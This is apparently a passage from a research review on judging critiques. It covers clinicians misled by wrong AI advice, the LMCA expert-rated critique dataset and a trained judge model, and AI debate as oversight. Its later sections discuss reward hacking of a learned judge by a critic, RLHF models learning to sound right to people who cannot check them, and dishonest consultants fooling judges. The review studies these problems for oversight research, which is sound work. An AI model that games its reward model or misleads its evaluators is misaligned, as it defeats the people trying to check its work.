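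A harsh verdict was some evidence that the reviewer had found a real problem. In the 2008 study, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomization was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. But verdicts also depended on whether reviewers knew the authors' names. In the earlier experiment, reviewers who didn't know the names found about as many errors as those who did, but were less likely to recommend rejection.

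Someone reading a critique has an easier job in one respect, because the critic has already identified the alleged flaw. But if the critique itself contains a hidden mistake, the reader is in the same position as the BMJ reviewers. If five people read independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. On average, though, 70% of the panel will miss it, so the average credence shift will mostly reflect readers who were fooled. Asking each reader what they found would help. Real readers are also less independent than this, since biased randomization was the error the BMJ reviewers found most often in all three papers.

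Training reviewers had little lasting effect. ASAPbio, an organization that works on scientific publishing, reports that trained BMJ reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A checklist may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior reviewers used an online tool that covered nine aspects of how a clinical trial is reported. They judged 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, against 5.03 for the journals' usual review. However, checking whether a paper contains the required information is easier than checking whether an argument is sound.

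### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Wrong advice resembles a misleading critique more closely than a planted error does, because it pushes the reader towards a particular mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

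| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough idea of how strongly an expert's agreement supports a suggestion. If every wrong rating came from following the wrong suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists would have agreed with about 80% of both right and wrong suggestions, so their agreement would have been no evidence that a suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists would have agreed with 82% of right suggestions and 55% of wrong ones, so their agreement would have multiplied the odds that a suggestion was right by only 1.5. The real factors are probably somewhat higher, because some of the wrong ratings must have been the radiologists' own mistakes.

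The table overstates how far the wrong suggestions moved people because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, includes unaided readings. When an AI system wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% unaided to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers it dropped from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. This suggests that expertise offers some protection, but the study had only nine readers, so the very experienced group probably had three people.

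### Doctors misled by language models

Language models can give reasons as well as answers, which makes their advice more like a critique. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

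Those averages include the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on these, the wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, got a more reassuring result. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation, and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. Wrong advice hardly changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, who had to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases.

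But without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also doesn't change when the AI persuades a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with another. The study's best evidence for the value of experience is a comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

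The form of an explanation can strongly influence even specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25 to 31% of the time if they saw it with little or no explanation, and 30% of the time if they saw it with step-by-step reasoning. But when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each, radiologists gave the wrong top answer 63 to 80% of the time.

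The lists and the step-by-step explanations were both around 200 words long, so length doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a list makes it look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. If so, a critique that raises several possible replies and dismisses them might have the same effect. These percentages don't measure persuasion alone, though, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided.

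Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning also had the highest overall accuracy, 12.2 points above those who had no AI. This may be partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

Spitzer and colleagues also found that the correctness of the explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a similar result from 457 clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they used a biased AI system with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognize the bias.

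### Why experts catch some errors and miss others

One explanation, which Xu gave Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. The study's data partly support this. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

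Asking readers for a credence before they see a critique provides some of the same protection, because they have to commit to a view. Writing down their reasons too would probably help more, since a credence of 70% alone gives them nothing to check the critique against.

The expertise that protects a reader can be quite narrow. In Xu and colleagues' study, participants who knew more about skin conditions deferred less often, even after accounting for the difference between physicians and students. An alignment researcher may be as easy to mislead as a layperson if an objection depends on a theorem or a biological fact from outside her field.

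Wrong advice can also change what experts look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A critique could similarly draw attention away from the part of a proposal that answers it.

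Some changes in confidence are simply a matter of trust. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, it was about as often because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. A study of critiques should therefore ask readers what changed their minds. A reader who reports having missed an assumption gives better evidence that the critique is sound than one who reports that the critic seems to know the field.

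Telling experts to be careful isn't enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. More specific warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's score on a benchmark and, for every case, a traffic-light rating based on the verdicts of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two kinds of information separately. On conceptual questions, other models might also rate the same bad arguments as sound, and their ratings would then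 make the problem worse.

### Experts who don't use good advice

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a critique that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without access, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Xu and colleagues' physicians also gained less than they could have. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help they put the right disease first in only about 33% of cases. They included it among their top three in about 60%, so many took the advice seriously but kept their own first choice.

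Neither study shows that physicians rejected correct advice because it conflicted with their views. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study may not have known how to get good answers from the model. The small shifts among forecasters who debated AI risk could mean that experts dismissed good arguments, but nobody yet knows which side was right.

Skeptical experts can reply that most objections to their views fail. Suppose an expert has learned that only one in ten is sound, and that a sound objection is three times as likely as an unsound one to look convincing at first reading. An objection that looks convincing then has only a 25% chance of being sound, so she is right to doubt it, even though she will sometimes dismiss a good one. But she learned these odds from human critics. An AI critic might be right much more often, or its developers might have trained it until its unsound objections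 look as convincing as its sound ones. And if she readily accepts equally weak objections to views she dislikes, her skepticism comes more from her preferences than from her experience.

Skeptical readers can still be very useful judges of critiques. If a reader changes her mind after 20% of sound critiques and 2% of unsound ones, each change of mind raises the odds that the critique is sound by a factor of ten. When she doesn't change her mind, the odds fall by less than a fifth, so it would be a mistake to treat her small shifts as evidence that a critique is bad.

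### From diagnoses to conceptual questions

Doctors often find out whether they were right, because a biopsy comes back or a patient recovers. The alignment researcher has never had such feedback on whether honesty carries over to models that don't exist yet. She knows the literature and can tell whether a critic has misdescribed it, but her sense of which arguments turn out to be right is largely untested. The medical evidence that experts can be misled therefore probably applies to her better than the evidence that experience helps them resist. If radiologists follow wrong suggestions despite years of feedback, researchers without feedback may well do so too, while the resistance of experienced doctors might depend on that feedback.

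Researchers also have more time, which is a reason to expect them to do better. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had about 12 minutes per case, whereas a researcher can spend days on an important objection and reconstruct the argument herself. These experiments didn't vary the time available, so they don't measure how much extra time would help.

Peer review is closer to judging critiques, because reviewers assess an argument in a text. But the errors in the BMJ study broke accepted rules for clinical trials, and conceptual arguments have few such rules. Experts often disagree even about how strong an objection is. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Unsound conceptual critiques may often make similar errors, such as attacking a version of the proposal that nobody holds.

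People who have worked on honesty training would be sensible judges of the objection to the alignment proposal. They should record their credences and reasons before reading the objection. They would need at least a day, a list of things to check, the full proposal and the data behind any results the critic cites. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary on epidemiology, points out that journal reviewers seldom have the data or code for the analyses they assess. If the objection depends on a result from another field, the panel should include someone from that field, and that person's change in credence should count for more on that point than the others'.

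## Can experts rate how far a critique should move a reader?

One could ask the alignment researcher and her panel how far an objection should move a reader, instead of how far it moved them. Cooper and colleagues asked experts this about critiques in philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Each entry in their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a position with a critique and at least one expert's ratings of that critique. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

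### Judging the argument and leaving the question open

The project relies on people being able to agree about an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. In the paper's example, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory. Bob might object that our moral reactions to the trolley problem seem to depend on more than the consequences of an action, or that utilitarianism works poorly when infinite amounts of good are at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection challenges something more central and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues therefore think arguments are easier to judge alongside the claims and replies they respond to.

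As evidence, they point out that few large philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often recognize the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This suggests that experts can agree on which arguments matter, but the ratings need them to agree on how far an argument should move a reader. Two philosophers may both call the trolley problem important while one thinks it nearly refutes utilitarianism and the other thinks it exposes an unreliable intuition.

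### Seven ratings and a predicted drop

The experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
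| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength matter most here, because the rubric (the written instructions for raters) defines their product as a drop in credence. Raters imagine a reader who had found the position compelling. The product is the proportion of her credence that the critique should remove:

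credence after = credence before × (1 − centrality × strength)

In one of the rubric's examples, a position rests on two claims, *X* and *Y*, either of which would be enough to establish its conclusion, *Z*. *X* and *Y* are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, so the credence in *Z* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If *X* turns out to be false, only *Y* is left and the credence in *Z* falls to 0.50. That drop is a third of the original credence, so a critique that attacks only *X* has a centrality of about 1/3.

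This loss shrinks in proportion to the critique's strength. Suppose the critique only halves the credence in *X*, from 0.50 to 0.25, so its strength is 0.5. The credence in *Z* then falls by one sixth, to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which matches 1/3 × 1/2.

The alignment researcher's drop from 0.70 to 0.40 was 0.43 of her starting value. If experts gave the objection a product of 0.43, she reacted about as strongly as it deserved. If they gave it 0.10, she should have dropped only to 0.63.

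This product makes more sense as the share of a position's support that the critique removes than as a likelihood ratio. It would take her colleague from 0.95 to 0.54, whereas her likelihood ratio took him only to 0.84. The rubric also describes strength using a reader who starts at a credence of 1, and Bayes' rule would never move such a reader. If the product is a share of support, it overstates the deserved drop for readers who have other grounds for believing the conclusion.

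The rubric partly allows for this. When the position is an argument, the product applies to the update that the argument produced. A critique can therefore score 1 for completely refuting the bad argument for infinitely many primes. Someone who believed the conclusion only because of that argument should lose the confidence it gave her, while someone who knows Euclid's proof should remain as confident as before.

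Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or peripheral but strong. One position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, frees voters from having to think strategically. One critique of it is that someone who likes A and B almost equally may still do better by voting only for A. One rater gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the raters agreed almost exactly on how much the critique should matter. The team therefore compares only the products.

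### What raters have to ignore

Cooper and colleagues rate correctness separately because a critique can refute a position despite making some false claims, or be entirely true without weakening the position. A critique with one correct argument among many wrong ones should generally get the same product as the correct argument alone, though its mistakes lower its correctness rating and can lower its overall rating. An accurate nitpick gets full marks for correctness but a product near zero. A reader's credence shift would mix correctness with the product.

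But a critic trained on the product alone would have a reason to include every objection it could think of, since failed objections wouldn't lower its score. The overall rating discourages this better, because raters start from the product and then adjust for errors, clarity, insight and padding. A perfect refutation in a confused, error-filled text might get only 0.5.

The mock proof about Aunt Dahlia shows why the reasons have to be rated apart from the conclusion. These are the ratings of the bad critique, which finds an "ought" in the first premise, and of the better one, which finds it in the second:

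| | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of premise 1, three experts | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Critique of premise 2, three experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

According to the experts, someone who had accepted the proof should lose at most a tenth of her confidence after reading the first critique and all of it after reading the second. A study that measured only whether readers had moved towards the truth would still credit the bad first critique, because the proof does fail.

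Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength score. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, then "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 unless the critique adds an argument. Rejection by most specialists can be a good reason to doubt a view, but their verdict presumably rests on arguments, and a rating that counted the verdict would partly measure how popular the conclusion is. Scoring critiques by expert opinion and then giving them points for citing it would also be circular. The product covers only the reasons in the text, so it is smaller than the full shift a rational reader might make.

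Raters also have to imagine a reader who has never thought of any objection to the position, so they don't rate a critique lower because they already know it. This removes the problem that familiar arguments caused in the AI worldview contests.

Under another rule, an easy repair to a position normally reduces a critique's strength somewhat, but not if the position proposes a method. A critique that finds a loophole in an alignment technique should score highly even if the loophole is simple to patch. If the alignment researcher patches her proposal and stays at 70%, the critique could still get a high rating.

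It is harder to specify what the imagined reader knows. One position in the dataset is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. Raters therefore have to decide whether to score the critique as it would seem to a newcomer or to someone who knows the objections. The team tried to balance the two but didn't always agree on how.

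### Rating logic and rhetoric side by side

Researchers can also ask people to rate persuasiveness and logical quality separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses 1,271 arguments on 20 topics that crowdworkers compared in pairs 13,952 times. The workers chose the better argument by its logic, by its rhetoric (how well it would persuade an audience) or by its dialectical quality (how far it would help to resolve the disagreement). The Bradley–Terry model, also used to rank the debaters in the persuasion experiments, turns these choices into a score for each argument on each dimension.

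An argument that ranked far higher for rhetoric than for logic would be the kind that makes credence shifts misleading. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed. A worker who found an argument moving may also have thought it more logical, and there is no way to tell from a single verdict.

Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 open models to make the same comparisons. The best one, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had an agreement score of 0.493 with the workers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its rankings of the arguments correlated with the human rankings at 0.327 to 0.477. The models gave consistent answers, changing at most 7.75% of them across three runs. But without a figure for agreement between people, it isn't clear whether the models misjudged the arguments or the human labels were unreliable.

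### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues did measure agreement between people. Four to six experts rated each of 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique, not just because others disagreed.

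The team measures the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on the overall rating. Identical ratings have a distance of 0.

| | Distance from the experts' average final rating |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison slightly favors the experts, because each expert's own final rating is part of the average. With four raters, the distance from the average of the other three would be about a third larger. That would raise 0.069 to roughly 0.092, still well below GPT-5's distance. But GPT-5 didn't take part in the discussion, so the experts' first ratings are a fairer comparison. In those ratings, the expert furthest from the average was 0.127 away.

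Much of the improvement may not have required meetings. Before seeing the others' ratings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own, and her distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could look at language models' ratings as she rechecked, but thought they helped little compared with checking again. If all six experts attended both meetings in full, the discussion took nearly an hour of expert time per critique.

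Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. Discussion reduced the vast majority of them to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters, which is still large. If one expert gives the objection to the alignment proposal a product of 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, the researcher should end up at 0.56 according to the first and 0.35 according to the second. The raters also found strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to rate precisely, and sometimes couldn't give a reason for their differences there. The researcher's reaction, at 0.43, falls within this range.

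Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can reduce it. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both have lived with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the first free to walk. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found this comparison.

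The last one concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions by relocating households if necessary. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the experts disagreed about whether anyone making this proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

One rater could not settle either of the last two disagreements by showing another a mistake. For some critiques, leaving such a disagreement unresolved may be right, and a single average would then make the deserved shift look more definite than it is.

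### Good judgement or a shared outlook?

Raters can agree because they recognize the same merits or because they have learned to think alike. The four experts who rated all 52 critiques wrote the paper together, and all now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques currently in the dataset. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have been rated by only one person.

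The group also rates some of its own writing. One position is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld, one of the raters. The long critiques that team members wrote, in a recognizable style, nearly always got high ratings. Those critiques may be better, since experts wrote them for this purpose, but the group might also have rated them highly because it favors its own style of argument.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect more than a common outlook. The experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion, so a shared conclusion can't explain their agreement. Cooper also moved closer to the others' final ratings when she rechecked hers alone. That shift can't be due to pressure from colleagues, although similar training might explain it.

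As an outside comparison, the team tests whether language models rank critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper. If a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between her ratings of them, so swapping critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The average error was 0.173 for random answers, 0.158 for GPT-3.5, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. More capable models came steadily closer to Cooper's ratings, which would be surprising if the ratings were merely one group's taste. But the models may have learned from writing by people with a similar outlook. They may also partly have learned to recognize who wrote a critique, which the team says is an easy way to score well.

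Cooper's method of correcting her ratings may also favor the models slightly. She rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best language models. This catches some of her mistakes but misses any that the models also make.

Overall, the validation shows that trained people can apply the rubric consistently. Their agreement is also good evidence that the ratings are right when a rater can point to the error, as in the critiques about Aunt Dahlia, but it is much weaker evidence when a critique depends on an intuition. Intuitions caused less disagreement than interpretation in this group, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this might not hold for other raters.

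Philosophers with no connection to the group could test this by rating the same 52 critiques, but the dataset is still available only on request. According to the 2025 release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the team would usually consider requests only from people or organizations it knew, or whose work it could evaluate very easily, for example because someone it trusted vouched for them. The team said it lacked the capacity to assess others properly.

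The question matters beyond the original project because others have started to use LMCA as a benchmark. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether training a model to avoid risk has side effects on its conceptual reasoning. If the ratings favor one school of argument, such checks will favor it too.

### How well do models predict the ratings?

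LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the team launched in August 2026. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

GPT-5 was the best judge of critiques in the 2025 tests. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because they expect an ideal judge to get only about 85 on LMCA. The other two tests contribute at most 40 of the index's 100 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

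Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The ceiling is 85 because the experts' ratings contain noise that no judge could predict. But a score near 85 would show only that a model agrees with these experts about as well as possible. A judge more accurate than the experts would lose points wherever they were wrong.

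A correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings. If a model rated every critique 0.2 higher than the experts did, its LMCA score would still be perfect, even though its ratings would imply much larger shifts in credence. Anyone using a model to estimate how far a critique should move a reader would first have to check how close its ratings are to the experts' ratings.

### Training a judge on the ratings

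*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes how the team also trained a judge, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, directly on the experts' ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and the researchers took the average of the digits weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training pushed these probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating. If the researchers had trained only on the average, the model could have matched a middling rating by dividing the probability between the top and bottom of the scale.

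They repeated the training on five different splits of the data. Each time, the trained model ranked unseen critiques more accurately than the original model, and it closed about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge that reasoned at length before answering.

Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques. On one set of unseen critiques, the researchers looked at those that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

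| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher by the original model | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model scored both kinds of critique far too high, but it gave top marks to worthless critiques about three times as often when a language model had written them. A judge could also stop giving such high marks by becoming stricter with everything, but that wouldn't improve its rankings. The trained model's rankings did improve, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the change.

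Fluent or confident writing might explain why the original model preferred the machine-written critiques. Another explanation is how the team built the dataset. They generated large numbers of critiques with language models, had the best model judges rate them, and then picked some that the judges disagreed on and some that the judges rated highly, including some they had overrated. The worthless critiques selected this way were therefore more likely than usual to fool a model. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Still, the 29% is probably higher than the rate at which ordinary worthless critiques from a language model would fool the original model.

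To test whether the judge had only learned to recognize a style, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques, and it still did better than the original model. On Mandarin translations it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions, but this may be because they had stopped training early. When they trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three in one division, the ranking error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 on the English critiques and from 0.084 to 0.055 on the Mandarin translations.

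Even the original model gave nearly the same rating to a critique and its rewording, so its high ratings for worthless machine-written critiques are unlikely to be a matter of word choice. The cause must survive a paraphrase, as a plausible but mistaken idea easily does. For example, the objection that Aunt Dahlia's first premise "already contains an ought" sounds right in any wording. The test rules out a judge that simply memorized phrases, but a judge might still recognize the kinds of objection that experts tend to dislike without following the argument.

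The researchers want to use such judges as reward models to train a critic to write critiques that the judge rates highly, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The judge was trained on only a few hundred critiques per division, while a critic in training could produce many thousands, including kinds that no expert has rated. Ordinary rewordings are an easier test, because nobody searched through them for ones the judge overrates. If experts regularly rated a fresh sample of the critic's work without seeing the judge's scores, they could tell when the judge's scores started to rise faster than their own.

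## Does hearing the other side make shifts follow the truth?

An expert who rates a critique has to notice any flaw in it unaided, but an opponent as capable as the critic could point the flaw out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such opponents in training. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. A system may lose the debate if it makes a claim its opponent can refute, so both should learn not to make such claims.

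### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose a judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes below a million, and Alice gives a false total. She then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to it, Alice divides that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice had given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

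Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking one advocate's evidence, and can settle problems in PSPACE, which experts believe is much larger, by watching two perfect debaters.

Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure after each statement. Irving and colleagues would therefore end a debate only when one side no longer expects further statements to change the judge's mind. Likewise, a credence recorded straight after a critique could still change once the other side replies.

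They also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, in which case no reply could persuade the judge to reject a false statement the judge already accepts. The method would also fail if the judge switched sides after every new statement, even the last. Researchers can detect this switching by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

### One advocate or two

Measuring what the opponent contributes requires a comparison in which the judge hears only one side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced one called consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a system learns to sound right to people who can't check it. It also resembles reading a critique by someone who would have attacked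 the position even if it were right.

Their questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used to study sophistry in models trained with RLHF. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns in the roles. The judge gave a credence after every round and decided when to stop.

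Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge.

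The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, and some participants were different by then.

### When better persuaders help the judge

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the advocates. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a statistically significant difference. Judges seemed to do better in debates and worse in consultancies when the advocates were skilled humans instead of GPT-4, though neither change was significant on its own.

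Khan and colleagues tested the idea with language models in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). The debaters again had a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models in that study helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness helped the judges further, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

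A simple model shows how this could happen, despite the evidence that optimizing for persuasion can mislead people. Suppose a story contains evidence worth 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. If two unskilled debaters each find half the evidence for their side, the right answer leads by 3 to 2. If two skilled debaters find all of it, the right answer leads by 6 to 4. A single consultant has no opponent, so when the consultant argues for the wrong answer, greater skill raises the case for it from 2 points to 4 with nothing to offset the increase. Even in a debate, if the wrong answer had the more convincing case, more skilled debaters would widen its lead.

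The hidden text matters too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debates in which the debaters had no such extra information. According to Carro and colleagues, those debates didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Shifts towards the truth on controversial claims

Hardly any of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had an opinion about the stories beforehand, whereas experts usually have one about positions in their field. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. They judged 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and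 consultants, with access to relevant sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

Before and after each session, judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Rahman and colleagues used these answers to calculate a truth-aligned confidence shift, the average change in confidence weighted by correctness. Confidence seems to count as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so a judge who goes from 60 confidence in the wrong answer to 40 in the right one would score +100.

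| Judges | Format | Accuracy before → after | Truth-aligned shift | p-value of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | +15.3 | < 0.01 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | −12.6 | 0.05 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | +14.6 | < 0.01 |
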